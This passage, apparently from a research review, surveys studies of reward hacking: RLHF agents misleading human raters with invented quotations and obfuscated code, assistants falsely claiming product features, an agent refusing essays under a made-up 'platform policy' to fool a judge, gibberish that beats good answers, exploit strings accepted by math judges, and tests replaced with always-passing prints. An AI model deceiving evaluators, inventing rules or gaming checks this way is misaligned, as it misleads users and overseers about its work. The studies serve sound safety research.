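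Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the document answers, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the documents and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did badly during practice, such as people who simply agreed with the assistant, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than average. They had three minutes for each document question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

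| Set-up | Rise in approval | Rater error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Documents, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The false positive rates cover only questions that the agent got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. In the first set-up, raters ended up wrong more than half the time, although some of these errors come from counting "unsure" as disapproval.

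Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first set-up, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters can't account for these results either. The raters also didn't put in less effort. Document raters used their full three minutes both before and after the agent's training, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained agent's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

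Wen and colleagues also trained agents with correctness as the reward. These agents became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that errors in the training reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers won approval

The document assistant invented evidence both before and after training, but training made the inventions more plausible. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. The trained assistant backed the wrong answer with quotations full of precise economic figures, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

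The trained assistant also became better at choosing genuine quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. In a story about robots called Belphins, it argued that they were an alien race and quoted passages that seemed to fit. Checking that the quotations were real would not have exposed the mistake. Its arguments were also more consistent. The untrained assistant sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily.

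The trained programming agent wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater had written, although it had never seen those tests. Its code was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled conditions. On one problem, the untrained agent put a key step in a separate function, where raters could quickly find the error. The trained agent's program had no such functions, so raters relied on tests, and the program passed every test they wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, while the untrained agent's program, which the raters had rejected, passed 58.3%.

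The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Their probe did little better than guessing on the agent trained with RLHF, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The reward channel was intact throughout. The agents produced only text, and nothing suggests that any of them altered a score. They never trained on verdicts from the 45 people they misled. The document agents learned from models of other people's judgements, and the programming agent's reward involved no human verdict. The agents learned tricks that worked on a stand-in for the raters, and those tricks also worked on people with the same weaknesses. The experiment therefore doesn't show an agent learning the weaknesses of a particular rater.

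### The dispute over the document questions

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to extend this work, so they reran its code. Their trained agents gave the same letter, either A or B, to about 98% of questions. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argues that major bugs may explain a large part of the original findings.

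The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although the underlying model could take in 4,096. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and classified most questions as unanswerable from the shortened versions.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the assistant's argument, but not the story, so they could score the argument only on whether it sounded right. Wen and colleagues show these inputs in their table of training data, but they do not discuss the story's omission, and they describe the set-up as standard practice.

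Under these conditions, training could improve little except the agent's persuasiveness. An agent that can't see the relevant part of a story has to guess, and reward can't make its guesses more accurate. The agent can still make its argument more convincing by inventing quotations, which carry no penalty when the reward model has no text to check them against.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the agent and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the agent reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

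In another run, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but again shortened the stories and left the passage out of the reward model's input. Accuracy was much lower than in the corrected run, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but the original decline with rising reward must also have depended on the older model or the lack of a reasoning step. They didn't test these two changes separately.

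They also didn't repeat the human study. Their corrected agent still got more than a quarter of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how convincing people would have found those answers. They didn't rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model either, though it was missing the same passage. For the programming task, they inspected the code without retraining the agent. A length limit had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. They left these gaps partly because each corrected run took eight high-end processors about three days.

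The original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid them. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They now describe their agent as a *model organism*, a system built to study a failure. They maintain that its deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

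This reply justifies withholding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the agent. A reward model without the passage is an extreme version of a hurried rater. But hurried raters are no reason to hide the passage from the agent, and a developer who discovered that an agent couldn't see the document it was answering questions about would fix the problem.

The critique gives no reason to doubt that raters accepted the trained agents' wrong answers more often. The document experiments no longer support the broader claim that ordinary RLHF produces such agents. They show what can happen when neither the agent nor its reward model has the evidence. The programming result holds up better, but its reward was unusually narrow, requiring the agent to pass only two easy tests.

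Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on users' ratings has already led to misleading behavior in deployed products. Their correction also isn't evidence against securing the channel, which was equally secure in the original and corrected experiments. What the agent learned depended on what it and its evaluator could see.

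### A shopping assistant that says yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. A customer needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices of three products. The assistant has a table of their features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it unspecified, and recorded how often the assistant told the customer that the product had it.

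| What the assistant's table says | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8B, and the older Llama-2-7B changed similarly. In one conversation, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The assistant said before training that the table was unclear about the cheapest microwave, but after training it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

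The assistant had not simply become confused about the products. The researchers asked it directly whether a product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the assistant's beliefs and its claims to customers. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs exactly, or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29.

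Some of the misleading answers contained no false statement, so a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss them. *Paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead, increased by 57.8%, the largest rise among the four kinds of misleading language in the study. It also became more harmful. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Paltering lowered this score by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

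Almost none of these ratings came from humans, despite the name RLHF. The trained assistants came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, in which a larger language model played the customer and supplied the preferences. Another model labelled the misleading language.

In *Machine Bullshit*, people only checked the model's labels, so the large increases in the table are evidence about training an assistant to satisfy a simulated customer. In the main check, 1,200 participants judged answers from 30 scenarios in a related test. They barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels matched the majority view in 70–90% of cases. A further 300 people usually agreed with the model after reading its reasoning, but *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges that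 the reasoning probably influenced them.

*RLHS* includes an experiment in which 200 people played the customer. Half of them used an assistant trained in the usual way, on the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat. The others used an assistant trained with *hindsight*, meaning that the simulated customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement before giving feedback. The assistant's sales talk didn't affect this simulated outcome, so raising false hopes no longer led to better feedback.

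| Assistant's training | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People gave the two assistants almost identical ratings after the chat. If these ratings had set the reward, a perfectly secure channel would have given both assistants about the same reward, although one led people to far worse purchases. With the usual assistant, a person's rating did not correlate significantly with the value of their decision.

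This experiment compared two trained assistants and didn't include the untrained one, so it doesn't show how much RLHF changed outcomes for human customers. It was also limited because participants chose questions from a short menu and read replies that the assistants had written in advance.

### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when something goes wrong with their verdicts, using a technique from psychology called *choice blindness*. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

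Wu recruited 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After some choices, Wu showed participants the response they had selected on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

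In one case, a participant preferred an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then swapped in the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. In 21% of the swaps, participants gave reasons like this one that clearly drew on the swapped-in response. In another 34.5%, their reasons drew on the response they had really chosen, so they kept some memory of the choice even though they didn't object. In a further 35.5%, their reasons were too vague to match to either response.

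Participants made their choices before the swap, so a system that recorded those choices would have had the right ones, and the 91% is therefore not an error rate for training labels. The page showed only one response at a time, whereas professional rating software often shows both at once. The sample was small, and language models classified the written reasons.

The result is more relevant to the channel than to the quality of raters' judgement. Software that replaces a rater's choice with its opposite tampers with the channel, which an unhackable channel would prevent. If the channel is not secure, asking raters to confirm their recorded choices seems a poor way to detect the tampering.

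To test the effect of labels that really are wrong, Wu also flipped a share of the preferences in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for better and worse responses, and it took about 33% to do the same to a larger model. The usual quality check, the share of unseen pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, showed little of the damage. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

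Flipping half the labels removes any information about quality from them. A reward model trained on these labels still gave longer responses higher scores. When it picked the best of up to 64 responses, the scores it gave its picks rose with the number of candidates, but a reward model trained on clean labels scored those picks no higher than randomly chosen responses.

### Persuasion by frontier models

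The trained agents in these experiments were small by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person.

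The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did an average of eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then studied their own transcripts and what the AI would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 275 people compared individually with the AI models beat the models' average.

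The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, this number closely tracked how far opinions moved, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also barely tell when their partner was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

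Another experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser about Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These results don't carry over directly to people who grade AI work. Policy opinions have no answer key, and participants had no document to consult and no payment for being right, whereas graders often have both. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments don't show whether training on approval would lead models to do it unasked. Graders also usually read a finished answer instead of holding a 14-minute conversation.

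Graders are in one respect more vulnerable to persuasion than voters. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. Fading protects people who have time to reconsider before they act, but it doesn't protect a reward, because the channel delivers the grader's verdict before the effect fades.

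### What changes a rater's error rate

None of these experiments varied time, evidence, expertise and difficulty one at a time. The clearest result, from *RLHS*, concerns evidence. The same people rated the same conversation twice, and learning whether a purchase met their requirement lowered the usual assistant's average rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. This information probably helped because it was independent of what the assistant had told them.

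Evidence doesn't help raters much if they lack the time to consult it. The document raters in Wen and colleagues' study had the whole passage and still accepted most of the trained assistant's wrong answers. The researchers didn't test a longer time limit, so we don't know how much another ten minutes would have helped. More time may help less when the evidence is weak. The programming raters used most of their ten minutes and could run the code, but they wrote simple tests of the kind the agent had learned to pass. Running the full APPS tests would have exposed every wrong program.

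When a rater's time is fixed, an assistant that makes more claims leaves less time to check each one. Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so their result doesn't show that a word limit alone would protect raters. A developer could easily test a word limit separately.

There is little evidence on how well expertise protects raters from being misled. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability. Their programmers accepted fewer wrong outputs than their document raters did, but also had more time, better tools and a different task. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. That difference is modest, and because both figures compare AI with human persuaders, they don't measure how well knowledge protects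 people from either.

Difficulty matters partly because errors on close pairs damage the reward model more than errors on easy ones. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the reward model stayed largely intact if the flipped pairs were the easiest to tell apart, but lost almost everything it had learned if they were the closest. A rater who gets the obvious cases right can therefore still produce a poor reward model.

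Raters may be more careful when they recognise that a task is hard. After the model was trained, Wen and colleagues' programming raters were mostly 75% confident when they approved wrong programs, while document raters were more often 100% confident when they approved wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the programmers knew how easily they could miss a bug. Making raters more suspicious in general has a drawback, because the theory of partly informed evaluators predicts that an agent may then put its effort into proving that it did the work. But when a rater is only 75% sure of an answer, that uncertainty shows that someone else should check it.

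## Experiments with model judges

Suppose nobody can edit a judge model's weights, its computer makes every calculation correctly, and its scores reach the agent unchanged. The agent then finds a passage of text that makes the judge give a top score to any answer containing it. This case is hard to classify because the judge is both an evaluator and part of the software that the engineers have secured.

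One can reasonably argue that this is tampering, because the passage affects the judge much as an exploit affects a program. An agent that uses the *Super Mario* bug to set its own score is clearly tampering, even though it only presses permitted buttons.

The two cases suggest a test, which is whether the agent altered a component or every component processed a permitted input as built. In *Super Mario*, the agent's moves make the game run code that changes the game's memory, so the agent has altered a component. The passage doesn't change the judge's weights, and the judge will score the next answer as it would have anyway. By this test the agent has manipulated its evaluator, as it would by showing a rater an invented quotation. The designers didn't want the judge to respond this way, but that doesn't make it tampering, since they didn't want raters to believe invented quotations either.

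The test also settles some similar cases. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model write access to its tests, and it replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. That altered a component, so it was tampering. If a judge has tools and a text persuades it to open the score file and change a number, that is also tampering, just as it would be to talk an administrator into editing the script. The case of a judge that keeps notes between answers is less clear. A text that gets the judge to write a flattering note has a lasting effect, but so does an assistant that charms a human rater, and in both cases the change is in the evaluator, not the channel.

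Classifying the passage as manipulation matters because the flaw is in the judge's weights, where security engineering can't remove it. Even a formally verified computer would run the judge exactly as those weights specify.

### Gold models and proxy models

Researchers need some measure of the truth to find out how far a judge's scores drift from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores. Many later experiments copy this design.

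The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let *d* be the distance that the language model has moved from its starting point. (Formally, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) The researchers found that these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- choosing the best of *n* answers: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

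Here *α* measures the early gain and *β* the damage that builds up. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the gain is gone by *d* = *α*/*β*, twice the distance of the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers also tried a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

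*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data would help. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as

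√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Raising *K* much beyond log *M* brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 10%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

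In all of these experiments, the score from the stand-in for human judgement counts as the truth, so a trick that worked on both the proxy and the gold model would look like a success.

### An agent that learned to refuse

This happened in an experiment that Liu, Yu and colleagues reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Some judges learned to give a score immediately, while others, the *reasoning judges*, learned to reason in writing first by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

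They then trained three language models against each kind of judge. Most of the agents trained against judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it.

With the reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. A developer who didn't read the outputs would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

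One request was for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The agent trained from Llama-3.1-8B replied that it couldn't write essays "per platform policy". It added a line marking the end of the response and wrote below it that the response had correctly refused the task and offered alternatives. Then it wrote out an invented policy banning essays, personal development plans and questions about which habits to change. The researchers read more than 100 of this agent's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

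In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, concluded that the refusal was correct, stated "There's no adversarial content", and gave a 9. The judge was fooled, because it formed a false belief about the rules. Its instructions had told it to check for answers crafted to win a high score, and had marked where the answer began and ended. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times, including versions aimed at this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

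The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the creative writing questions, the agent scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just below o3, which scored 92.4%. On the hard technical prompts, the agent scored only 39.1%.

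A second agent, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It invented extra requirements, presented them as part of the user's request, and met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the requirements as genuine and mark the other answer down for not meeting them.

The agents trained from the two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. So the result shows that a small agent can find such a strategy, but not that every agent will.

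### Why agreement didn't reveal the problem

Before training any agents, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b rated the agents later trained against each judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its agents |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
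| 14B, no reasoning, with a scoring guide from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose, through the trick in at least one case |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose |

Gold scores fell for agents trained with the judge that had the highest agreement. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but training with them led to opposite results.

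Agreement did not reveal the judges' worst mistakes, partly because the test answers came from ordinary language models that were not trying to exploit these judges.

The other reason is that agreement only measures resemblance to gpt-oss-120b, which had the same weakness. A perfect copy would score 100 and still accept the invented policy. The judges that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seem to have learned its weaknesses along with its standards, so tricks that worked on them also worked on the original. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' agents learned to exploit a stand-in for human raters and then misled real ones.

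### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A judge's worst errors can be far larger than the invented policy suggests. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked reward model on a public benchmark called RewardBench 2. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model writes a response to a prompt as a sequence of tokens, each of which has a number.
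2. A fixed rule changes what the numbers stand for. One version shuffles the vocabulary at random. The other reads the numbers with a different model's vocabulary.
3. The result, now meaningless, goes to the reward model with the original prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce sequences that score higher after the change.

The attacker needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights, so the attack works even when the reward channel is unhackable.

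| Response | Average score | Beats GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Trained gibberish, different vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of text in several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

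If we read these as Bradley–Terry scores, the average gap of 26 points between the shuffled gibberish and GPT-5's answers means that a rater would prefer the GPT-5 answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis, rare, enormous errors like this one make optimisation dangerous. The error is also very hard to find by accident. Random tokens scored badly, and before training only about 1% of the shuffled responses beat GPT-5's answers. In the version with a different vocabulary, even the first 1,792 tokens of a successful response scored below GPT-5's average, and the score rose sharply only after the remaining 256 were added.

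A second reward model, built on Qwen3, also scored gibberish produced through training above GPT-5's answers in more than 90% of cases. This is evaluator manipulation, because the reward model processed a permitted text as it was built to do. "Fooling" and "pleasing" don't describe it well, though, because a score alone doesn't show that the reward model believes or likes anything.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of gibberish, because the attack creates it by deliberately scrambling the language model's output. Anyone who read the output would also notice it. The experiment shows how wrong a leading reward model can be, but gives little evidence about which errors an agent will find on its own.

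### Which flaw will an agent find first?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, addressed that question with judges that check answers to mathematics problems. These judges are given the correct answer, yet some accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is right. The researchers collected 14 such patterns and measured how often each judge accepted them.

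A judge's flaw can affect training only if the agent happens to produce the pattern and the judge then accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as

exposure = propensity × false positive rate,

where the *propensity* is the share of the agent's outputs that follow the pattern before training, and the false positive rate is the judge's rate for that pattern alone. Multiplying by the number of outputs per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

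In one run, the agent wrote 256 outputs per step. The two main patterns available to it were a claim of authority, beginning "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms", and a claim that the answer could be proved by applying certain theorems.

| Pattern | Propensity | Judge accepts | Rewarded exploits per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 |
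| Claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |

The agent exploited the claim of authority first, which at the start of training would earn more than twice as many rewards as the claim of a proof. An audit of the judge alone would have picked out the claim of a proof as the bigger danger. Use of the claim of authority began to rise sharply at step 60, within the range of 44 to 153 that the researchers had predicted before training.

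Their main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, naturally produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them in different amounts to its earlier fine-tuning data, except in three control runs. They counted an exploit once a pattern's frequency had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations, which happened in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, the pattern with the highest false positive rate in 6, and the pattern with the highest propensity in 2.

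A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was again a poor guide to whether agents would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and agents exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and agents exploited it in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Larger judges weren't necessarily safer either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 release and the largest judge in the runs, accepted the lone "{" on about 85% of problems. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no agent exploited it.

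### Why hard problems make it worse

All the exploits in the main runs appeared on hard problems, which the agent had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no exploit became common, even when a pattern's exposure was high.

The training method explains much of this. The agent writes eight answers to each problem, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, an accepted answer gets a learning signal of

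√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*).

On hard problems, the judges with exploitable flaws accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which produced a signal of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, and the signal was 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore changes the agent about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer in its group to be rewarded. Thaman's agents also took more shortcuts when tasks required more honest work, although those agents were no longer being trained.

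Exposure predicts only which exploit comes first. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, it no longer scores above the group's average, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake it. In three of four runs where the first exploit had the lower false positive rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300.

Blocking one pattern at a time also helps little. Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the pattern that had appeared first in an earlier run. The agent found another, and the first exploit came only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

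The evidence comes from one small agent trained for 300 steps, and the researchers had planted most of the patterns. In the main runs, the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of examples, and exposure still correctly identified the first exploit every time. No control run without planted patterns led to an exploit, so these patterns may pose little danger to a model that doesn't already produce them. An audit of known patterns would also have missed the invented usage policy, which emerged only after hundreds of steps.

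### Ordinary wrong answers

Plausible wrong answers are one kind of output that can exploit a judge, and agents already produce them in large numbers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows some of the results on problems the agents had not trained on.

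| Judge | Agent | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Many of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The agent set out each step correctly but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the strongest of the Qwen2.5 judges, accepted the answer.

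No planting was necessary, perhaps because the judge already rewarded wrong answers often. Early in training with the 3B judge, the smaller agent got about 76% of its 64 answers per step wrong, and the judge initially accepted about 26% of wrong answers. The exposure formula therefore gives about 13 rewarded wrong answers per step, compared with 3.3 for the claim of authority. The comparison is loose because the wrong answers contain many different mistakes rather than one repeated pattern.

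Wang also trained both agents with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger agent's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' errors seem to explain why it did not improve when they supplied the rewards. The smaller agent did not clearly improve even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may have had other causes.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were more robust, but even the 7B judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead in ability over its agent failed sooner, although some researchers expect a judge to fail mainly when it is weaker than the agent. With only 12 pairings of judge and agent, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the lead from that of the judge's own ability.

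### A model that marks its own work

A model can also judge its own answers, and at first this can work well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kind of school mathematics. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly the same as that of a model trained with the correct answers.

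With further training, the reward continued to rise, but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Stopping earlier would have avoided the drop, but choosing when to stop requires an independent measure of accuracy.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's own verdict with those of three other models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the agent found phrases that most of the panel would endorse.

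Including the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a fraction of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers did this for 10% of problems, and it declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward, which is the logarithm of the judge's confidence, may also matter. Raising the judge's confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge is given the correct answer and its confidence falls to 0.1%, the reward drops to about −6.9. Being caught therefore lowers the reward roughly 70 times as much as a little extra persuasion raises it. This penalty works like the fine in the earlier auditing example and could make rare checks effective.

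This remedy gives the judge evidence that the agent can't influence. For school mathematics problems, that evidence is the correct answer, but a request for a story or personal advice has no correct answer to show the judge.

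## Feedback gathered from the model's own answers: preference data and user ratings

When there is no correct answer to check against, developers have to rely on people's reactions, usually to answers the agent wrote. An answer can therefore affect the agent's reward twice, once when it earns a score and again when it becomes part of the data that determines how later answers are scored.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

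*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. In its smallest example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names, "banker" or "doctor". Success comes more easily in banking, so the child gets a reward of 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's.

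Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother. Both parents answer honestly and the child hears them correctly, but the child has still chosen its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

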